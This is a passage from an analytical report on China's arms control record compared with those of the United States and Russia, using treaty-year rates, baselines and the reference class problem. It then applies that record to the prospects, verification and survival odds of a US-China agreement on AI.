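| 1992 | ABM and INF treaties in force; large cuts agreed | Joins the NPT but not the cuts |
| 1996 | The same treaties in force; testing halted | Signs the test ban |
| June 2020 | ABM and INF treaties left, Open Skies exit announced; New START in force | Declines talks because its arsenal is far smaller |
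| November 2023 | No new exit; Russia has suspended New START | Discusses arms control in Washington |
| 2024 | No new exit | Suspends the talks over arms sales to Taiwan |
| April 2026 | New START has expired | Refuses talks on arms control and strategic stability |
| November 2026 | No exit reversed | Agrees to a dialogue on nuclear risks |

China refused to join nuclear cuts long before the United States left arms control treaties. According to Gallagher, China insisted in its first disarmament speech to the General Assembly, in 1971, that the two countries with the most nuclear weapons should go first. It set its conditions for joining in 1982, 19 years before President Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

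The 1990s are the best test of whether China responds to American and Russian restraint, because the ABM and INF treaties were in force and both countries were cutting their arsenals. China did respond, and Gallagher argues that it joined the NPT in 1992 partly because the superpowers had renounced military superiority, abolished a class of missile, agreed to deep cuts in long-range weapons and pulled their short-range nuclear weapons back to their own territory. It also joined because it had grown more worried about India's nuclear programme and because the United States had made membership a condition for fully carrying out a nuclear trade agreement. Gallagher doubts that trade alone would have been enough. China then signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature and the test ban treaty in 1996.

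China still did not join the cuts. American restraint probably helped bring China into treaties with wide membership, but there is no sign that it brought China closer to limiting its own warheads.

Beijing can correctly reply that Washington and Moscow never fully met its 1982 conditions. Both have more than halved their arsenals, but neither has stopped improving its weapons. However, China's conditions have also become much vaguer, and no American cut would clearly satisfy them now. In its 2025 white paper, China asks for "drastic and substantive reductions" instead of a cut of half, gives no figure, and says that it will join "when conditions are ripe".

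China has joined at least one arms control treaty after an American exit. President Trump announced in 2019 that the United States was abandoning the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, and China joined it in July 2020. Fu boasted on Twitter about the decision to ratify. An American exit can make joining a treaty more attractive to Beijing, because China then looks better by comparison.

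China's silence about Russia's conduct also weakens the claim that broken or abandoned treaties made China unwilling to negotiate. If they had, its officials should object to Russia's conduct too. Instead, Sun urged the United States in April to "seriously consider" Russia's proposal on what should follow New START. Beijing may single out the United States because American missiles threaten China and Russian ones do not. In that case, its real grievance is about American weapons, and treaty compliance matters less.

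The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty may well have affected which weapons China builds and how many it thinks it needs. China was already concerned about missile defence in 1999, two years before Bush gave notice, when it joined Russia in sponsoring a UN resolution to preserve the treaty. The white paper lists "missile penetration" among the capabilities that China is improving. But the withdrawal cannot explain China's refusal to negotiate, which began while the treaty was in force.

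### Taiwan, the April refusal and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023. China did not follow up, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In July 2024, China's foreign ministry publicly confirmed that the talks were suspended. If the stated reason is the real one, China suspended them because of American arms sales, not American withdrawals from treaties.

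Both countries had a history of breaking off security contacts over other disputes before this suspension. Military contacts between them broke down after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and again after Taiwan's president spoke at an American university in 1995. China suspended them in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The United States ended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Any arms control channel between Washington and Beijing is therefore likely to be at risk whenever they quarrel about Taiwan, even if the channel itself is working well.

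In April 2026, Sun turned down the American proposal for talks on arms control and strategic stability because, he said, Washington was shifting the burden of disarmament onto others. That argument restates the 1971 position. Elsewhere in the speech he complained about treaty exits, but he did not give them as his reason for refusing.

The tone improved in May, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", the South China Morning Post reported. Days later Xi and Putin issued a joint statement that criticised the Golden Dome missile defence plan and blamed Washington for letting New START expire, according to Gulf Today (2026).

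On 19 November the three presidents met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points are about UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration contained no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

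The Shenzhen promise suggests that American treaty exits are not what keeps China from talking. Between April and November the United States reversed none of its exits and continued with Golden Dome, yet China moved from refusing one dialogue to hosting the launch of another. China probably responded differently because the American proposal in April was for arms control, which could have led to limits on China's growing arsenal, while the Shenzhen dialogue covers risks and proliferation, includes Russia and commits nobody to numerical limits.

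The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate. This single omission is only weak evidence that China's position is changing, since Xi was speaking at a summit where he wanted to be a gracious host, and Chinese diplomats had repeated the demand in New York six months earlier.

### Disappointment or pretext

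In Gallagher's account, China has made progress on arms control when its leaders believed that the United States and others were moving towards China's ideas about security, but its leaders have repeatedly been disappointed.

The test ban is her best example. China accepted the ban although it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States. It wanted the monitoring system to include satellites because it could not match American intelligence, but it lost that argument. The US Senate then rejected the treaty, and two years later Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. By 2002, a Chinese official who had argued for the concessions of 1996 would have had few benefits to point to.

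Gallagher also explains why an American withdrawal from a treaty might trouble Beijing more than its legal effect would suggest. American negotiators tend to start with numbers and inspections and expect trust to follow, while Chinese officials first want to settle whether the other side sees China as a partner or an adversary. If so, they will take the loss of a treaty mainly as information about American intentions, even if China never belonged to it.

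Gallagher wrote in August 2019, two years before researchers found the silo fields. She treated China's small arsenal as evidence of restraint and noted that China had "not (yet)" begun a major nuclear build-up in response to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. The later build-up means that one of her main pieces of evidence now needs a separate explanation, but it does not refute her. She tied China's restraint to its confidence that it could retaliate after an American attack, and Beijing may have lost that confidence.

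Sceptics think China uses this history as a pretext. Richard Weitz, whom Gallagher quotes, accused China of "free-riding at the world's expense". In this view, China benefited for decades from treaties that bound only Washington and Moscow, and now cites their collapse as a reason not to join the next one. The INF Treaty fits this view well, since it left China free to build a large force of the missiles that the superpowers gave up.

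Beijing also gives up nothing by making these complaints, and they have grown louder as its arsenal has expanded. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), China's 2019 defence white paper contained criticisms of American policy that the 2015 edition had lacked. That change has an innocent explanation, though, because by then the Trump administration had left the Iran deal and was about to leave the INF Treaty. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* points out that the 2025 white paper was the government's first full statement on nuclear policy since the silo fields became public. The 2025 paper devoted more words to American conduct than to why China needs so many new weapons.

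The pretext reading is more convincing on China's refusal to join nuclear cuts, because China refused before the American exits and has kept refusing under very different American policies. Gallagher's reading better explains why China accepted so much in the 1990s and has accepted no new limit on its nuclear forces since. Chinese officials may sincerely resent the American exits while their leaders find that resentment useful. The sceptics also go too far if they mean that China rejects arms control in general. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants.

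The United States could learn more by offering something that Beijing says it wants, such as a limit on Golden Dome. If China gave nothing in return, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Washington has good reasons not to make that offer, but it could much more easily ask how large a cut in American weapons Beijing wants. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would leave about 1,700 in the American stockpile, nearly three times as many as China has. Trump is not careful when he recounts private conversations, and Beijing does not seem to have confirmed the offer. If it did, Washington would have a condition it could test, far more specific than anything in the white paper.

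## Which baseline is fair

Chinese officials compare their country with the United States when discussing treaty withdrawals but reject the comparison when discussing arsenals. In February 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called it "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to demand that China join three-way nuclear talks, because its arsenal is smaller than the American one and its security situation is different, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). American officials also switch baselines. They group China with Russia and the United States when they want it in those talks, but judge it by its own promises when they accuse it of secret testing. Both governments can defend each comparison because the comparisons answer different questions, but it is a mistake to use the answer to one question to settle another.

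### Four baselines and what each is for

An absolute baseline compares a state's conduct with what it promised. This is the right baseline for assigning blame, because a government that breaks a promise has still broken it even if many others did the same. By this standard, China's refusal to publish a warhead total is not a fault, because it never promised to publish one. Its long delay in ratifying the test ban treaty is a mild fault, because it promised in 2009 to pursue ratification. A secret nuclear test would be a serious fault. The weakness of this baseline is that a state can avoid all blame by promising nothing.

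Comparing a state with another great power shows whether its record is unusually bad, and can help a government choose a partner. A small country deciding whether to rely on a Chinese or an American guarantee can compare the two records. But if Washington wants limits on Chinese missiles, only Beijing can agree to them. The alternative is no agreement, and an agreement with a partner that has a poor record may be better than none if inspections are good enough. The United States made several useful treaties with the Soviet Union, whose record was much worse than anything anyone has proved about China.

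States with nuclear arsenals of similar size face some of the same pressures, so comparing them helps show whether a demand on China is reasonable. For example, the British and French records suggest that withholding warhead numbers is less unusual than American officials imply, but that the speed of China's build-up is very unusual.

The same state's earlier conduct is usually the best starting point for a forecast. China still has the same ruling party, and its officials still worry that inspectors will spy. But the forecaster has to choose a period, because China's conduct has changed over time. According to Gallagher, China refused to sign the NPT in 1968 because it thought the treaty discriminated against developing countries, and in the 1980s it made nuclear export deals that more established suppliers had turned down. According to *In the Nuclear Field*, by China's Ministry of Foreign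 Affairs, China then joined an agreement on international safeguards in 1988, the convention on protecting nuclear material in 1989, the seabed treaty in 1991 and the NPT in 1992. Since signing the test ban in 1996, it has accepted no new limit on its own nuclear forces.

The choice of baseline changes the forecast, since China would be expected to join the next treaty if the early 1990s are normal, but to keep building its arsenal if the starting point is 2019. In Gallagher's account, China became more careful about nuclear exports when foreign trade made it more vulnerable to American sanctions, which suggests using the period whose incentives most resemble the present ones. For nuclear weapons that is probably the recent period, because China can now afford a large arsenal and has a hostile relationship with the strongest nuclear power.

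### "The United States did it too"

A critic might say that China, unlike other great powers, signs treaties in bad faith, and cite its failure to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as proof. A defender can reply that the United States signed the treaty on the same day and has not ratified it either. This comparison answers the claim that China is different from other great powers, but not the simpler complaint that China promised to pursue ratification and has not ratified.

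A forecaster has a different question, such as how likely China is to ratify the next treaty it signs. The US Senate's 1999 vote against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is no evidence of how China's leaders decide, so it should hardly raise the forecaster's estimate. It may even lower the estimate if the forecaster treats China as a typical great power, because the American failure to ratify and Russia's revocation of its ratification are two more bad outcomes for that group. The argument that clears China of unusual bad faith is then a reason to expect the usual great-power conduct, which has been poor on this treaty.

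American conduct belongs in a forecast when China's choice depends on it. If the United States resumed nuclear explosions, a Chinese test would become much more likely, because China would face less diplomatic backlash for it. But predicting how Beijing would respond to a future American decision requires evidence about Chinese behaviour, and a list of past American failures provides very little of that.

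### The reference class problem

A forecast based on past cases depends on which cases the forecaster picks. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner, and both figures may be accurate. China is a great power, a one-party state, a nuclear power facing a stronger rival, and a long-standing member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each description puts it in a different group of states, with a different rate of leaving or breaking treaties.

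The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that most useful accounts of probability face a version of this difficulty. Many philosophers had thought it affected only accounts that define probability as a frequency. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, China has one probability of leaving a treaty given that it is a great power and another given that it is a one-party state, and the two do not contradict each other. Hájek concedes that a person who has to act still needs to know which of those probabilities to use.

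Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, as an insurer does, but cannot solve it for one individual. A diplomat forecasting China's behavior is in the second position. China is a single country that has joined a handful of major arms treaties, and nobody can rerun its history to see which comparison group would have given the best predictions.

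No single reference class is correct, but some are worse than others. A class is more useful if its members share the causes of the outcome and if it was chosen before anyone saw which answer it gave. It also helps to try several classes, because the choice matters little if they all give similar rates. If the rates are far apart, anyone who quotes only one is overconfident.

### Exposure

A state cannot leave or violate a treaty that it never joined. A fair comparison therefore has to divide each state's withdrawals and violations by its exposure, which is the number of binding limits it has been under multiplied by the years it spent under each. If two states each have a 2 percent chance of leaving any given treaty in any given year, the one with 200 treaty-years behind it will have left about four treaties and the one with 50 will have left about one. The first will look much less reliable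 even though the two are equally reliable.

Dividing by years still treats all treaties as equally demanding. A year under a ban on putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, which none of these states seems to have wanted to do, is a much weaker test than a year under a cap on missiles that the generals want.

### Why states keep the treaties they join

States also tend to choose treaties they already expect to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She finds few mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district or at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

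Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by depth, meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. By that measure, many famous agreements were shallow. SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement of 1979, let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) similarly concludes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and START I, which cut long-range warheads by about 40 percent, went deeper, but they are cautious even about these because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

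A model of tariff agreements shows why deep treaties are harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5 percent survives if each side punishes cheating for two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Those numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the naval treaty of 1922 fits the pattern. It was unusually deep, and every major party broke at least one of its terms. For example, the United States was allowed to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and both ended up closer to 36,000.

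The best-known statistical test of whether treaties change behavior concerns monetary policy rather than arms control. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad. Earlier research had found that these countries were up to 27 percent less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) examined the same countries before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the last four years before signing. In those years they already behaved like signatories. She concluded that the promise itself had little effect and mostly identified countries that would have complied anyway.

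Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select countries willing to comply and hold them to it. That seems right in general, and von Stein's case may exaggerate selection, because the Fund discouraged countries from signing until they had removed most of their restrictions. Arms control treaties have no comparable body screening countries before they sign, but the evidence on their effects is less clear. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of whether the NPT limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with varying results.

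China appears to choose its treaties selectively, since it has never joined one that limited its arsenal and has not ratified the test ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of China than the NPT did, because China had to declare former weapons plants and open its chemical industry to inspectors. The BWC may have required the most, if China had a biological weapons programme to give up, and China's compliance with that treaty is also the most in doubt.

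A clean record under easy obligations is weak evidence of how China would behave under hard ones. It is the right evidence, however, for judging whether China will keep another treaty that it joins freely and that requires little sacrifice. The record becomes misleading when the new treaty would require much more, or when outside pressure pushes China into a treaty it would otherwise have refused.

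### Counting treaty-years

The following illustrative count is original to this report. It covers nine binding treaties from 1997 to 2026: the NPT, the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, Open Skies, and three treaties that limited long-range nuclear forces (START I, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START). START I expired in December 2009, according to TASS. The Moscow Treaty ran from June 2003 until New START replaced it in February 2011, according to the Arms Control Association. The count excludes the test ban because it is not in force. A state gets one treaty-year for each 1 July on which it belonged to a treaty, even if it had suspended its participation.

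| Treaty-years, 1997–2026 | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, BWC and CWC | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| ABM Treaty | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| INF Treaty | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| START I, Moscow Treaty and New START | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Open Skies | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 173 | 173 |

The rate is the number of events per 100 treaty-years. The United States left three of these treaties, which gives a rate of 1.7 withdrawals (3 ÷ 173 × 100). Russia left one, Open Skies, which gives 0.6, and China left none.

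Each violated treaty counts once, however long the violation lasted, based on the State Department's latest public finding. The department has found Russia in violation of the BWC, the CWC, the INF Treaty, New START and Open Skies, a rate of 2.9 violated treaties per 100 treaty-years. Its latest findings include no violations by China or the United States, though it lists concerns about China's compliance with the BWC and the CWC.

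No independent body has formally ruled that any of the three states violated a treaty on the list, and most of these treaties authorized no one to make such a ruling. The closest to a ruling is the chemical weapons inspectorate's record that the United States and Russia both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their stocks. The Salisbury and Navalny poisonings do not count as rulings against any state, because the inspectorate named no culprit.

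| What the count includes (events per 100 treaty-years) | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals only | 0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| State Department violations only | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Withdrawals and State Department violations | 0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| The same, with its concerns about China counted as violations | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Withdrawals and missed chemical weapons deadlines | 0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
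| Withdrawals and violations alleged by Russia | 0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Withdrawals and State Department violations, only for the NPT, BWC and CWC | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

If Russia does the scoring instead of the State Department, the United States moves from second place to worst. Russia has accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty, New START and the BWC, and counting those charges gives the United States a 3.5, the same score Russia gets from the State Department. The State Department deserves more trust as a scorer, because outside evidence supports several of the American charges and much less of it supports the Russian ones.

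The State Department's reporting also varies from year to year, so China's score can change even when its conduct does not. In 2005 the department said that China kept some elements of an offensive biological weapons capability in violation of the BWC. Counting that finding would give China 1.1 violations per 100 treaty-years. The 2018 compliance report covered only Russia under the BWC, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and a year later the department added profiles of other countries.

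The choice of treaties matters as much. *Multilateral treaties comparing China and the US* (2021) includes an April 1997 military agreement between China, Russia and three Central Asian states about their shared border area, which a list built around American treaties leaves out. Adding it would give China nearly 30 more treaty-years and lower its rate from 2.2 violations per 100 treaty-years to about 1.7, the same as the American rate. Adding the test ban treaty could instead make China's record look worse. Someone who counted the treaty as a signed commitment and accepted the American charge about June 2020 would find one Chinese violation in 120 treaty-years, or 0.8 per 100, and no American violations. Someone who relied on the test ban organisation, which could not tell what had happened that day, would find no Chinese violations either.

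The weight on withdrawals is a matter of judgement. If a violation counts as 1 and a withdrawal as *w*, the United States scores 3*w* and Russia scores 5 + *w*, over the same number of treaty-years. The American record is therefore worse than Russia's if *w* exceeds 2.5, and ties with China's if *w* is zero. Few people would call an open withdrawal more than twice as bad as a secret violation, but a government that had to destroy its own weapons at the start of a treaty might reasonably fear a withdrawal that much.

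China is not the worst of the three in any row of the table, but its zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. All of its 90 treaty-years come from the NPT, the BWC and the CWC, which the United States and Russia have not left either. The three American withdrawals all happened in the other 83 treaty-years, under treaties that China never joined, so China has no better withdrawal record than the United States on the treaties they share. China's record is also short. A state that left treaties at the overall American rate would have about a one in five chance of no withdrawals in 90 treaty-years (0.983^90).

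The American and Russian years under the six treaties China did not join are a better reference class for forecasting whether China would stay in a treaty that limited something it badly wanted. They contain four withdrawals in 167 treaty-years, or 2.4 per 100, which implies about a 78 percent chance of staying for ten years. This is a rough starting point, since one president made two of the four withdrawals and Russia's exit from Open Skies followed the American one. China's leadership changes less often than America's, which is a reason to expect fewer sudden exits. But China has no opposition party that could object to one, and nobody has yet seen it keep a limit that its military wanted to escape.

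## What the records say about an AI agreement

A treaty that limited advanced AI would require China to give up something it badly wants, and China has no record under treaties of that kind. Forecasters therefore rely on other states' records or on China's conduct under easier treaties. Their conclusions depend mostly on which cases they choose and how closely they think AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

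### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the most pessimistic forecast. They assume that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Communist Party decides whether anyone in China obeys one. China trails in the best models and chips, they add, so a limit that slowed everyone would help it catch up, especially if it kept working in secret. They think inspectors could not detect this, because the same model can write a legal brief or run a phishing campaign without any visible change. They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent instead.

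Their arms control cases are Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union and Russia. They discuss China's own record only on trade agreements, where they accuse Beijing of taking the benefits and avoiding the obligations. They cite the State Department's 2025 compliance report for Russian violations but leave out its entries on China, which mostly contain concerns.

The argument from Russian conduct to Chinese intentions depends on one-party states behaving alike, on the grounds that politics comes before legal commitments wherever the rule of law is weak. That is plausible, but it would also lead us to expect Russia to violate New START. Russia's rule of law is no better than China's, yet it complied with the treaty for about a decade while American inspectors could visit. The German case also differs from the Soviet one. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the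 Versailles limits and did nothing, so better inspections would not have helped, though penalties agreed in advance might have.

Denying China advanced chips is also hard to enforce. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They treat these cases as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, then recommend a policy that depends on tracking the same chips without China's help. They could fairly reply that a poorly enforced export control still slows China down, whereas a poorly enforced treaty might slow only the United States. But they cite estimates that American control of the key technologies will last another five to ten years, so denial would at best delay China.

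They also warn that an agreement could spread the technology. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared nuclear material and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. This worry has some basis in China's AI proposals, which call for fewer technology barriers along with new rules. But a treaty could limit how companies train models without obliging anyone to share technology.

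### Talks without a treaty

R Street favours talks with China but opposes any binding limit. Apart from its historical cases, its main reason is that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. R Street is right about parameters, but negotiators could count chips, computing operations or electricity instead. The Trump administration's position is similar to R Street's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

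Other writers want a standing arrangement with a narrow purpose. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on the 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024.

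China-US Focus doubts that an AI hotline would be worth much, given the problems with earlier crisis lines. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes to avoid some of these problems by keeping the channel voluntary and limiting it to dangers both governments share, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control over a model. The Center for American Progress (2026) also wants the two governments to discuss loss of control despite their distrust. Neither government has much to gain from deceiving the other on these subjects, which makes agreement easier. For the same reason, an agreement would be little evidence of whether either would accept a limit on its best models.

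### Chinese doubts about American policy

Chinese writers have their own reasons to doubt Washington. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected the United States to further tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official AI talks. Fudan University (2026), however, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

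The complaint in Asia Times is about restrictions that continue during talks, more than a future president withdrawing from an agreement. American policy on AI exports has also been erratic. In May 2025, the Commerce Department rescinded President Biden's rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the department again restricted China's access to chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Neither step broke an AI agreement with China, but they would not reassure a Chinese official trying to predict American policy five years ahead.

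Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* notes that leadership changes every four years. It argues that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear treaties limited weapons that governments owned. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a government that signed an AI treaty would be making promises about those companies' conduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it covers private industry, and China's acceptance of inspections under it is probably the most relevant part of China's record. But a chemical company can usually protect its most valuable secrets while showing that it is not making nerve agents, and an AI company would find it much harder to prove compliance without revealing its own.

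AI also has far more commercial value than nuclear warheads. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on one day in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model. Nobody sells nuclear warheads, so governments could cap them without hurting their economies. A serious limit on AI would therefore be much "deeper", in Downs and colleagues' sense, than most of the treaties China has joined.

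Satellites can find the largest data centres by their buildings and power supply but cannot show what the chips inside are doing. China's silos pose a similar problem, since outsiders can count them but not see inside. A treaty covering only the largest sites might also miss a lot. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for under $6 million, although Dodge and Hochberg think it relied on the outputs of Western models.

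A small violation of an AI agreement could matter more than one did under New START, when Washington judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit and considered that tolerable. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One undeclared model with that ability could do a lot of damage before anyone discovered it.

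Negotiators would struggle to keep up with the technology. Washington and Moscow started work on New START in the spring of 2009, and it took effect in February 2011, which is quick for arms control. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time. A treaty could let a technical commission update its limits, though senators may not like approving limits that officials can rewrite later.

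The speed of AI development also affects whether a country should worry more about its partner withdrawing or cheating. If a treaty required companies only to delay training and let them keep their chips, a country whose partner withdrew could restart quickly, but a partner that cheated for a year might gain a lead the other side could not close. Under such a treaty, a partner's history of secret violations should count for more than a history of open withdrawals. The reverse could be true if the treaty required a country to scrap its chips at the start.

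### What inspectors would learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer to stop. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. Under their theory, even an honest government can have a reason to refuse inspectors.

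Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They expect the most trouble with technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are spread throughout the economy. AI has both properties.

AI also makes the dilemma worse because an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the model, whereas seeing a warhead does not give an inspector a working copy. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that proprietary models make effective verification impossible.

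Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent methods for checking large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The technical methods are meant to check narrow facts, such as whether the chips ran the work their owner declared, without revealing the model. But engineers have yet to build or properly test some of this equipment, and whistleblowers would be at much greater risk in China than in the United States. Calling verification impossible is therefore too strong, but a government that signed a treaty today would be relying on unproven methods.

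The United States, like China, would probably be reluctant. In 2001 it rejected the bioweapons protocol partly to protect its drug companies' secrets, and American AI companies would have an even stronger case for protecting theirs.

### How often an agreement would survive

The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose China has an 80% chance of complying with an AI agreement and the United States has a 60% chance of staying in it. If the two are independent, the agreement has a 48% chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.6). It is slightly more likely to fail than to last, even though each country is more likely than not to do its part.

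The American figure has some basis in the record, but the Chinese figure is closer to a guess. The United States withdrew three times in 83 treaty-years under the treaties that China never joined. At that rate, its chance of still being in a treaty after 14 years is about 60 percent.

The two probabilities are unlikely to be independent, because the United States would be more likely to leave if it caught China cheating. Suppose it would stay only 30 percent of the time when China cheats. For its overall chance of staying to remain 60 percent, it must stay 67.5 percent of the time when China complies, so the agreement survives 54 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.675). However the two probabilities are related, these starting figures put the agreement's chance of survival between 40 and 60 percent.

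If Chinese compliance and American staying power are independent, raising China's chance of complying by ten points brings the agreement's chance of surviving to 54 in 100, while raising the American chance of staying by ten points brings it to 56. An American who wanted the agreement to last would therefore have at least as much reason to worry about the next US election as about Beijing. Someone who worried mainly about being deceived would still focus on China, since an agreement that collapses openly may do less harm than one that China secretly breaks.

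### What compliance under inspection proves

Suppose a forecaster thinks China is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable China has a 98 percent chance of keeping an inspected treaty and a 95 percent chance of keeping an uninspected one. An opportunistic China has a 90 percent chance of keeping an inspected treaty, because it expects inspectors to catch any cheating, but only a 30 percent chance of keeping an uninspected one. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster gives China a 62.5 percent chance of keeping an agreement without inspections.

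The forecaster then learns that China has kept an inspected treaty. The chance that China is reliable rises to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.45), or about 52 percent, and the forecast for an uninspected agreement rises to about 64 percent.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance that China is reliable | Chance that it keeps an uninspected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 62.5% |
| It kept one inspected treaty | 52% | 64% |
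| It kept ten inspected treaties | 70% | 76% |
| It kept one uninspected treaty | 76% | 79% |

Compliance with the first treaty barely changes the forecast because an opportunistic government also complies when inspectors are watching. Compliance with even ten inspected treaties is weaker evidence than compliance with one uninspected treaty, and the table overstates the weight of the ten by treating them as independent tests.

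China's conduct under chemical inspections is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under an AI agreement that nobody can check. Its testing moratorium and BWC membership would be much better evidence, since neither comes with inspections, but for the same reason outsiders cannot confirm that China has complied with either. The outlook is much better for an AI agreement with good inspections, because in this example even an opportunistic China complies nine times in ten.

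### The AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of official talks as modest. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

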